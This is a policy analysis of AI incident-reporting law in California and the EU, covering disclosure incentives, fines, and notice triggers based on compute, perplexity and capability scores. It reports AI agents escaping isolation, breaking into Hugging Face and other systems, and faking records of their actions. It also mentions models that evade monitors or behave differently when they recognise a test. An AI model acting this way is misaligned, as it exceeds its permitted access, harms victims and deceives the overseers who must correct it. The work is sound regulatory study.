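A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing such things is dangerous. In the earlier model, an incident would cost $50 million to admit and has a 20% chance of coming out anyway, so a company that faces no penalty for silence saves $40 million on average by hiding it. If the risk of a state lawsuit raises the cost of the incident becoming known to $100 million, hiding it saves $80 million on average. That risk makes no difference to whether an incident like the Hugging Face attack becomes public, because it was coming out anyway, but it gives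 companies a stronger reason to hide incidents that leave no trace outside the company.

OpenAI's behaviour so far shows little sign of this. It published its technical report after the attorneys general had threatened legal action, and its disclosure framework after California had opened a formal investigation. It may have wanted to regain trust, influence new laws or get ahead of journalists. But it published both documents before California sued, so it is too early to say what effect the lawsuit will have.

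METR, which investigated the incident independently, wrote that it was aware its work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stood by its substantive conclusions. But a government inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to be tactful than an investigator that depends on an invitation.

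Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, the companies that share most will face more scrutiny than those that share least. Requiring every frontier developer to report would reduce this unfairness and partly meet OpenAI's complaint that the state had singled it out. Lawmakers could also bar the state from using an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it, while letting prosecutors prove the same facts from the company's logs and staff testimony. That would protect reporting without excusing unsafe tests. Complete immunity would go too far, because developers would have much less reason to secure their tests if promptly reporting an attack on another company's systems freed them from all liability.

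## The European Union: fines for withholding information about AI models

The European Union can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for withholding information. For a large company, that could be hundreds of times California's $1 million cap. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China was the only other jurisdiction with such a requirement in July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026 and had not fined anyone by early December.

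### What developers have to do

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, poses this risk (European Commission, 2025). The Commission can also designate other models, and it alone enforces these rules.

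Under Article 55 of the Act, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
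- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

Evaluating a model and reporting incidents are information duties, while reducing risks and securing the model are duties to behave safely. California lets a developer choose its own precautions and holds it to them, but the Commission can decide that the precautions weren't good enough, even if the developer described them honestly and followed them.

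Article 55 of the Act also requires AI developers to test their models. This avoids the main weakness of the American duty to report chemical hazards, under which a company that never tests its products has nothing to report.

### How the Commission can investigate

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check its compliance. In each request, the Commission must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company remains responsible for answers its lawyers give on its behalf.

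If the answers aren't sufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or have independent experts do it. The office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the office. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that evaluators may need the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and any access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were looking at.

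METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it, and it had to accept limits on what it examined. The Commission doesn't need an invitation, but Article 92 is about evaluating models, so the Commission would probably have to rely on written requests to find out which manager allowed a test to continue.

Unlike California's emergency office, the Commission can also act on what it learns. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement.

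Article 93 lets the Commission ask providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties for all general-purpose models, but it oddly omits Article 55. The Commission would apparently have to evaluate a model before it could make the provider reduce a systemic risk. The text sets no such condition for restricting sales, which is a harsher measure.

### What the Commission can fine

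Article 101 lists four grounds for fining a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, the Commission could fine a company as disorganised as Cruise without proving that it meant to deceive anyone.

| Ground for a fine | Example | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a duty in the Act | Not reporting a serious incident, or securing a model badly | Missing information or unsafe conduct |
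| Not complying with a request for information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Leaving an escaped agent out of a list of incidents | Missing information |
| Not taking a measure the Commission asked for under Article 93 | Continuing to sell a model after a request to withdraw it | Unsafe conduct |
| Refusing access to a model for an evaluation | Withholding the model's weights | Missing information |

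The maximum fine on every ground is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

In the earlier model, a company facing a €600 million fine for not reporting an incident, and a 20% chance of discovery, would report incidents that cost up to €150 million to admit. Under SB 53's maximum fine, it would report only those that cost up to $250,000. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €15 million, so with the same chance of discovery it would report only incidents that cost up to €3.75 million to admit.

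These figures assume that the Commission always imposes the maximum. In practice it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission fined the larger company €60 million instead, an incident would be worth reporting only if it cost no more than €15 million, rather than €150 million.

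A misleading answer will probably be the easiest ground to prove, because the Commission can compare the answer with the company's own records. Prosecutors charged Boeing and Cruise over what they told regulators for much the same reason. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its turnover for an incomplete answer alone, whereas an inadequate answer to a Californian subpoena usually leads only to a court order to produce the documents.

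### When a cyberattack isn't a serious incident

The duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident", a term the EU defined for AI systems rather than AI models. In the Act, an AI model is a component of an AI system, which is something people can use, such as a program that screens job applications. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, lawmakers originally planned to regulate only systems, and added rules for models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They used "serious incident" in the new rules without adapting its definition.

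An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The Institute for Law & AI says that Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and that there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, and the agents didn't physically damage anything.

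The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) doesn't say that property must be physical, but its tests for property damage suit physical objects best. They include whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose and whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. These tests are easy to apply to a car that a robot has hit but hard to apply to a stolen password. However, the guidance is for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and expressly excludes incidents involving models with systemic risk.

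The word "irreversible" could exclude some frightening events. Under the draft guidance, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is hard to replace or records that nobody can reconstruct. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital restores everything two days later. If no patient suffered serious harm, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. California's definition has a similar flaw, since most of its categories also require harm.

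### The guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission has tried to close this gap in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a model that can steal its own weights can be the attacker as well as the target, so the guidelines arguably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

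The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) more explicitly requires companies that sign it to report any serious cybersecurity breach that their model directly or indirectly led to. Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the groups that drafted the code's safety chapter.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on how severe the incident is. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. California requires little more than a date and a short description of the incident.

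Signatories must also look for incidents by following news stories, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other outsiders a way to report problems. A company that does this should at least check whether an AI attack in the news involved one of its models.

Neither document changes the law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The code is voluntary, and Article 55 allows companies to use it to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI signed, so it would find it hard to claim it didn't know the Commission wanted to hear about cyberattacks.

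But a company could argue in court that the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act, not the code, that the Act's definition uses the word "property", and that following the literal definition wasn't negligent. The Institute for Law & AI replies that EU courts also consider a law's purpose, which here is to tell regulators about risks they can't see for themselves. That is a good argument for a duty to report, but a weaker one for a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. A court might well accept the duty and reduce the fine.

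Nobody has defined how bad a cybersecurity breach must be to count as serious either. In the Hugging Face case, the Institute for Law & AI points to the agents' escape from isolation, how many there were and the faked records of what they did. It wants the AI Office to publish a clear definition that includes both attacks by models and near misses that suggest a material increase in systemic risk. That last phrase could cause the same problem as the similar wording in California's law.

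### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act regulates only models that a company has placed on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The Act excludes models still in research or development. This is a serious limitation, because developers test and use their newest models internally before anyone else can, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

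A smaller part of that attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this was enough to bring the incident under the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers indirect causes, and a report that left out the main cause would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. However, every agent in a future incident might run on an unreleased model, and this argument would then not apply.

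The Act arguably also applies before a model is launched. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Some lawyers also think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though the Commission can't enforce this until the launch. Their reading wouldn't cover a model that the company never means to sell.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also treats a model as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. A developer that used such a model to run its own coding agents might therefore be covered, although one that ran them only in the United States could argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

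The Institute for Law & AI proposes extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU. This makes sense, because an agent that attacks a French company does the same damage whether or not anyone in France can buy access to it. But the institute concedes that the Act may not support such a wide reading, in which case lawmakers would have to amend it.

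### Which incidents OpenAI reported

Three incidents between May and July 2026 show how differently the same company can treat its agents' attacks.

| Incident | What OpenAI's agents did | When it came to light | Did OpenAI tell the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Flooded a public registry of software packages with hundreds of their own, some of which tried to steal users' login details | After the Hugging Face attack | No |
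| Australian Medicare portal, June | Breached a government health portal | The Australian government learned of it in September | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into the company's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack within days, and OpenAI then admitted its role | Yes |

This is roughly what the model of reporting predicts. Hugging Face was about to trace the attack to OpenAI anyway, so OpenAI lost little by reporting it. Staying silent about the other two incidents kept them out of the news for longer.

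But OpenAI may also have had legal reasons. Attempts to steal passwords aren't clearly serious incidents, and the Medicare breach may not have affected anyone in the EU. Information Age reported that Australia's prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". With only three cases and an unclear law, nobody can tell how much the low chance of discovery influenced OpenAI.

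Even a prompt report to the AI Office might not have helped Australia. Article 55 requires a provider to tell the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but not the victim. The registry's users needed to know quickly that some packages might steal their login details, and Australian officials needed to know that somebody had got into their portal. A duty to warn victims directly would help both groups more than a confidential report to the AI Office.

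The Commission might still be able to fine OpenAI over the incidents it didn't report, if they were serious incidents. The duty to report was already in force in May and June, and the Commission has five years from the day an infringement ends to impose a fine. It could argue that a failure to report lasts until the company reports. OpenAI would probably object that the Commission couldn't issue fines at the time.

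### The first requests for information

The Commission started cautiously. It prefers technical discussions with companies and may use its formal powers if those aren't enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. On 1 August, the day before those powers took effect, ARY News carried a Reuters report that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

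The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models have systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

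The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. During testing, Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet and got into three organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October and says the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations in the EU.

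The European Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. If the panel issued a formal alert, the AI Office could use it as grounds to evaluate a model.

By 6 December the Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January. The Commission would then have to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine before the end of 2026 is very unlikely.

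Both companies had made the incidents public in July, so any case would probably concern how safely they tested their models. Bloomberg's sources said that the attacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers told Euronews that the Commission has no power over such testing because the Act exempts research. The Commission may have a stronger case if either company gave it an incomplete answer. Because both companies sell models in the EU, it would be harder for them to argue that they didn't have to answer truthfully than to argue that the Act didn't cover a particular test.

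The AI Office may struggle to check the answers it gets. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

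Reports from employees could make up for some of this. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission announced a secure channel through which people who work with AI companies can report possible violations. The channel is open to more people than the special protections in SB 53, which cover only staff who manage catastrophic risks. If it raised the chance of discovering a hidden incident from 20% to 50%, a €600 million fine would make it worthwhile for a company to report incidents that cost up to €600 million to admit, instead of €150 million.

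### Should companies that report pay smaller fines?

Reporting an incident in the EU isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it isn't clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The Commission can still investigate what the company has reported.

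The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further, with a reporting safe harbour, like aviation's, that would protect companies from penalties. It also describes a milder version, which the AI Office could introduce through guidance. The office would presume that companies that report all their incidents are acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring rather than fining them.

A safe harbour could achieve more in the EU than in the United States, where there may be no fine to waive. In the EU, an agent's escape could reveal that the developer failed to assess risks or secure its model, and a fine for that failure could be the main consequence the developer fears.

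Suppose careless testing carries a €600 million fine and the Commission has a 20% chance of discovering the incident on its own. Under Kaplow and Shavell's approach, the Commission would offer a €120 million fine to a company that came forward. If the incident becoming known would also cost the company €50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, reporting would be cheaper on average only if the extra fine for silence exceeded €200 million.

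The Commission might not be able to threaten the full €800 million in fines for careless testing and withholding information, because the maximum for this company is €600 million. Article 101 doesn't specify whether the maximum applies to each infringement or to all of them together. If it covers them all, a company that already expects the maximum fine for its conduct would not face a larger one for hiding it. A safe harbour would then have to provide most of the incentive to report.

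Complete immunity would be a mistake for the same reason as in California. Developers also have less reason to trust the AI Office than pilots have to trust NASA, because the office both receives the reports and investigates the companies.

The milder version would be quick to introduce, but a company's lawyers would find it hard to rely on a promise of good faith, especially after prosecutors used Boeing's own disclosure against it. A published discount, such as 80% off the fine for an incident reported within 15 days, would be more convincing. The Commission already has discretion over the size of fines, so it could probably introduce such a discount without new legislation, although the Court of Justice could change the amount of a fine.

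If the Commission fines OpenAI over Hugging Face, which the company reported, but takes no action over RubyGems, which the company didn't report, other developers will conclude that they should report as little as possible.

The Commission can't waive penalties in other countries. It has to keep incident reports confidential, which should limit the damage to a company's reputation, but the Act allows EU regulators to share some information with their American counterparts. While California is suing OpenAI, the company's lawyers may not want it to tell the Commission anything it hasn't already told California.

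## Evaluation results and notice of capability jumps

Incident reports reach a government after something has gone wrong. Some laws and proposals also require developers to warn officials earlier, when a model has become, or is about to become, much more capable. The oldest of these duties depend on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model, which is easy to check but a poor guide to what the model can do.

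### Counting operations

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the US government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to give notice before the run, share the results of their safety tests and describe how they protected their models from theft (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

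The European Union imposes a similar duty at a lower threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. When it gives notice, the developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size.

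A regulator can check these notices because large training runs need so many chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days. An auditor who knew how many chips the company used, and for how long, could check the company's reported figure by multiplication. Belfield describes a proposal to catch secret runs by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be working on an unreported run, and the auditor doesn't need to see what it is computing to detect this.

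Belfield accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct. But people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas they can count the operations beforehand.

The count has become less informative as developers have found other ways to improve their models. Better training methods produce the same ability from less computing, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expects models below 10²⁶ operations to surpass today's best ones soon. It also points out that public data doesn't confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was above that line. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful once every new model from the leading companies exceeds it, because a notice then shows only that a company has trained another large model, not whether it is slightly better than the last one or far more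 dangerous.

SB 53 uses computing power to determine which companies it covers, but it requires summaries of the risks from internal models every quarter, so nobody has to decide whether capabilities have jumped. However, LawAI notes that the summaries need to cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a less thorough developer can report less to the state.

### Reports on internal models

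Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to specify what such reports should contain, because neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice does. They focus on models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. They include models that the public can also use, since a released model with access to the company's training systems can do just as much damage.

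They would have developers answer questions in four areas:

- Capabilities: how the model scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, how it differs from the company's public models, and what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones.
- Use: which tasks it does, whether it works without human direction for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
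- Safeguards: how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors.
- Governance: who can use the model, what they may not use it for, and what the company will do if the model behaves worryingly.

Developers would report test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some disclosures would help competitors. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research could also lead its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving summaries to the public and details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

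LawAI wants California to replace its present summaries with fuller quarterly reports on each kind of catastrophic risk and on risks from automated AI research. Developers would have to include any conclusion that a model has, or is likely to develop, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose substantially above the level in the last report, the developer would have to update the state within 24 hours.

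*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives special attention to automated AI research because it could speed up progress in every dangerous field at once. Developers would file confidential quarterly figures, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work a human had checked. They would also report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

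| Rule or proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | A training run above 10²⁶ operations | Before the run |
| EU AI Act | A model passes 10²⁵ operations, or its developer learns that it will | Two weeks |
| SB 53 | The calendar | Normally every three months |
| Charnock and colleagues | A major update to an internal model, or the calendar | 90 days at the latest |
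| LawAI | The calendar, or a risk substantially above the level last reported | Quarterly, or 24 hours |
| ARI | The calendar, or a material change in the automation of AI research | Quarterly, or four business days after discovery |

The proposals are better targeted than the older rules, but their triggers are vaguer. A developer can tell when 90 days have passed, but may honestly disagree with a regulator about whether a change was "major", "substantial" or "material", much as chemical companies disagreed with the EPA about the word "widespread".

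ARI modelled its filings on the reports that US-listed companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those reports also have to disclose material events. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) discusses why they might work. Sceptics attribute any success to shareholders, who can bring large lawsuits over omissions. Analysts also turn complicated filings into share prices that ordinary investors can use. ARI's filings would be confidential, so a regulator would have to notice any omission on its own.

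Even experts with unusual access find it hard to measure how far AI has sped up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. With such uncertain evidence, it would be difficult to fine a company for not recognising a "material" acceleration. ARI's blueprint partly avoids this problem because it specifies penalties for knowingly false statements in these filings and for failing to keep the required records, but none for missing the four-day deadline.

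Under ARI's proposal, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers a capability jump, so a developer can postpone the report by postponing the test. But if the deadline were counted from the jump itself, a developer could break the law without knowing it. Requiring regular tests and counting the deadline from when the results come in would avoid both problems.

### Perplexity as a common measure

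A numerical trigger would avoid much of the dispute over wording. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

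L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower numbers are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Developers measure pretraining loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, so it is available before anyone has tested the finished model for dangerous skills. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many ordinary tests have become obsolete.

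Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they might help competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models on text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A regulator receiving these numbers as they came in would have had good reason to start asking questions.

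Pachocki also proposes that developers agree not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the proposed limit a week later. But they didn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies observed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

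### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's curve, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss does not account for any capability a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These comparisons appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

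Kaplan also thinks developers could easily manipulate the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but it remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but detecting subtler versions might require reading the training code and data, or briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

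Companies can also get different scores without cheating, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If the first divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,950, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.67. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second model.

Davidmanheim says this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to object, though this doesn't make Kaplan's other arguments wrong. The token problem is fairly easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily create a shared set of texts for testing every company.

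Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's arguments are stronger against a limit than against a duty to give notice. A company that reaches a limit must stop, which could cost it billions, so it has a strong incentive to manipulate the score or change its training methods. A company that has to send a report loses much less. But if notice depended on perplexity alone, the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 still would not have triggered it. Pachocki acknowledged that progress outside pretraining is a problem, and Kaplan proposed tracking the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research,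 alongside loss.

### A numerical trigger, worked through

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one way to measure the finished model. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, which reflects progress from any stage of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speed-up roughly coincided with the spread of models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

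Suppose a law required a developer to notify the government whenever a model scored at least 10 points above the last model it had reported. The scores in Kaplan's article show which OpenAI models would have required a notice, starting from GPT-4o. The last column instead applies a rule that requires a notice after any clear fall in pretraining loss.

| Model | Capability score | Notice under the 10-point rule? | Notice under the loss rule? |
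|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Starting point | Starting point |
| o1 | 142.5 | Yes, up 15.5 points | No, loss almost unchanged |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | No, below o1 | Yes, loss lower |
| o3 | 149 | No, only 6.5 points above o1 | No, loss about the same as GPT-4o's |

Neither rule would have caught all three later models. A law could use both, since a notice is much less of a burden than a halt and a few unnecessary notices would do little harm. The law should also measure each rise from the last model the developer gave notice of, not the last one it trained. Otherwise a developer could divide a 15-point jump into three versions five points apart and never send a notice.

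A five-point rule would have applied to o3, but the scores may not be precise enough to support it. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. A five-point gap between two models could therefore be mostly measurement error. The law could deal with this by basing the trigger on the calculated score, regardless of the model's true ability, so that the developer would at least know when it had to report.

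The size of the change that triggers a notice also determines how often each company reports to officials. If the loss rule had required a notice for each fall of 0.03 in log-perplexity, OpenAI would have sent one about every 16 months at its earlier pace and every 10 weeks at its recent one. This is useful because reports become more frequent as progress accelerates.

An agency would need the power to update the trigger, because numbers in a statute can go out of date. Understanding AI describes how this happened with MMLU, a popular set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A rule that required notice of a 10-point improvement on MMLU would never have applied to any model after GPT-4. Epoch can add harder tests to its index, but it has also changed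 the scale. Epoch AI explained that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on an older version, so a law that required notice of a 10-unit rise would not have produced its first notice for more than 16 years.

A general score can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. A model that suddenly became much better at designing viruses, but no better at anything else, might gain only a point or two on the general score. A law would need separate triggers based on tests in fields such as biology and hacking, which are harder to build and more sensitive to publish.

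The penalty needed to make reporting a jump worthwhile depends heavily on whether the developer plans to release the model. Suppose that reporting would cost the developer $20 million because officials would ask questions and delay its plans, and that a developer caught not reporting would bear the same cost plus the penalty. If the developer is about to release the model, anyone will soon be able to test it, so the chance of discovery might be 90%, and a penalty of about $2.2 million would be enough. If only staff will use the model and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to be $180 million.

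Unreleased models can be large advances. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates how far ahead of the usual trend Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was on Epoch's index. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed test results showing a leap in hacking ability, among other findings, while the model was still unreleased. A company that said nothing could have used such a model internally for months before outsiders learned what it could do.

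### Weak tests and honest results

All these triggers except computing power and the calendar depend on the quality of the developer's tests. A developer can report a result truthfully and still leave the regulator badly informed. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in one attempt out of ten. If the developer lets it try five times, there is a 59% chance that it will fail every time, and the developer can honestly report that it never succeeded. With 50 attempts, still far fewer than the thousands a criminal could make, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

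Tests that involve people can also miss a real effect if they have too few participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed alone and 30% with the model. A study would need roughly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A study with ten people in each group would usually miss it, and the researchers could report no significant effect.

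Developers who must report dangerous results have a reason to choose the smaller study, as the earlier model of testing showed. ARI promises not to penalise any developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which weakens this incentive. But a dangerous result can still oblige the developer to take expensive precautions under its own safety framework.

A regulator could set minimum standards for tests, such as the number of attempts, the tools and time available to the model, and whether testers must switch off its training to refuse dangerous requests. The EU's Code of Practice is a step towards this because it calls for results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out its full ability. Someone still has to decide how much effort is enough, and a detailed standard could soon be as outdated as MMLU. Charnock and colleagues warn that two of the tests they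 recommend, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may already be becoming too easy for the best models.

A more modest rule would require developers to report the test conditions with every result. For example, a developer that reported no successes would also have to disclose that it had made only five attempts, so a statistician could calculate how weak the evidence was. This rule suits a regulator that doesn't yet know what a good test looks like. Publishing the details might also embarrass companies into running better tests, though confidential filings wouldn't create the same pressure. ARI would go further and require developers to explain why their methods are sufficient.

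Better procedures won't help much if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models are becoming harder to monitor. A reassuring result about a newer model's behaviour may therefore deserve less trust than the same result from an older model on the same test.

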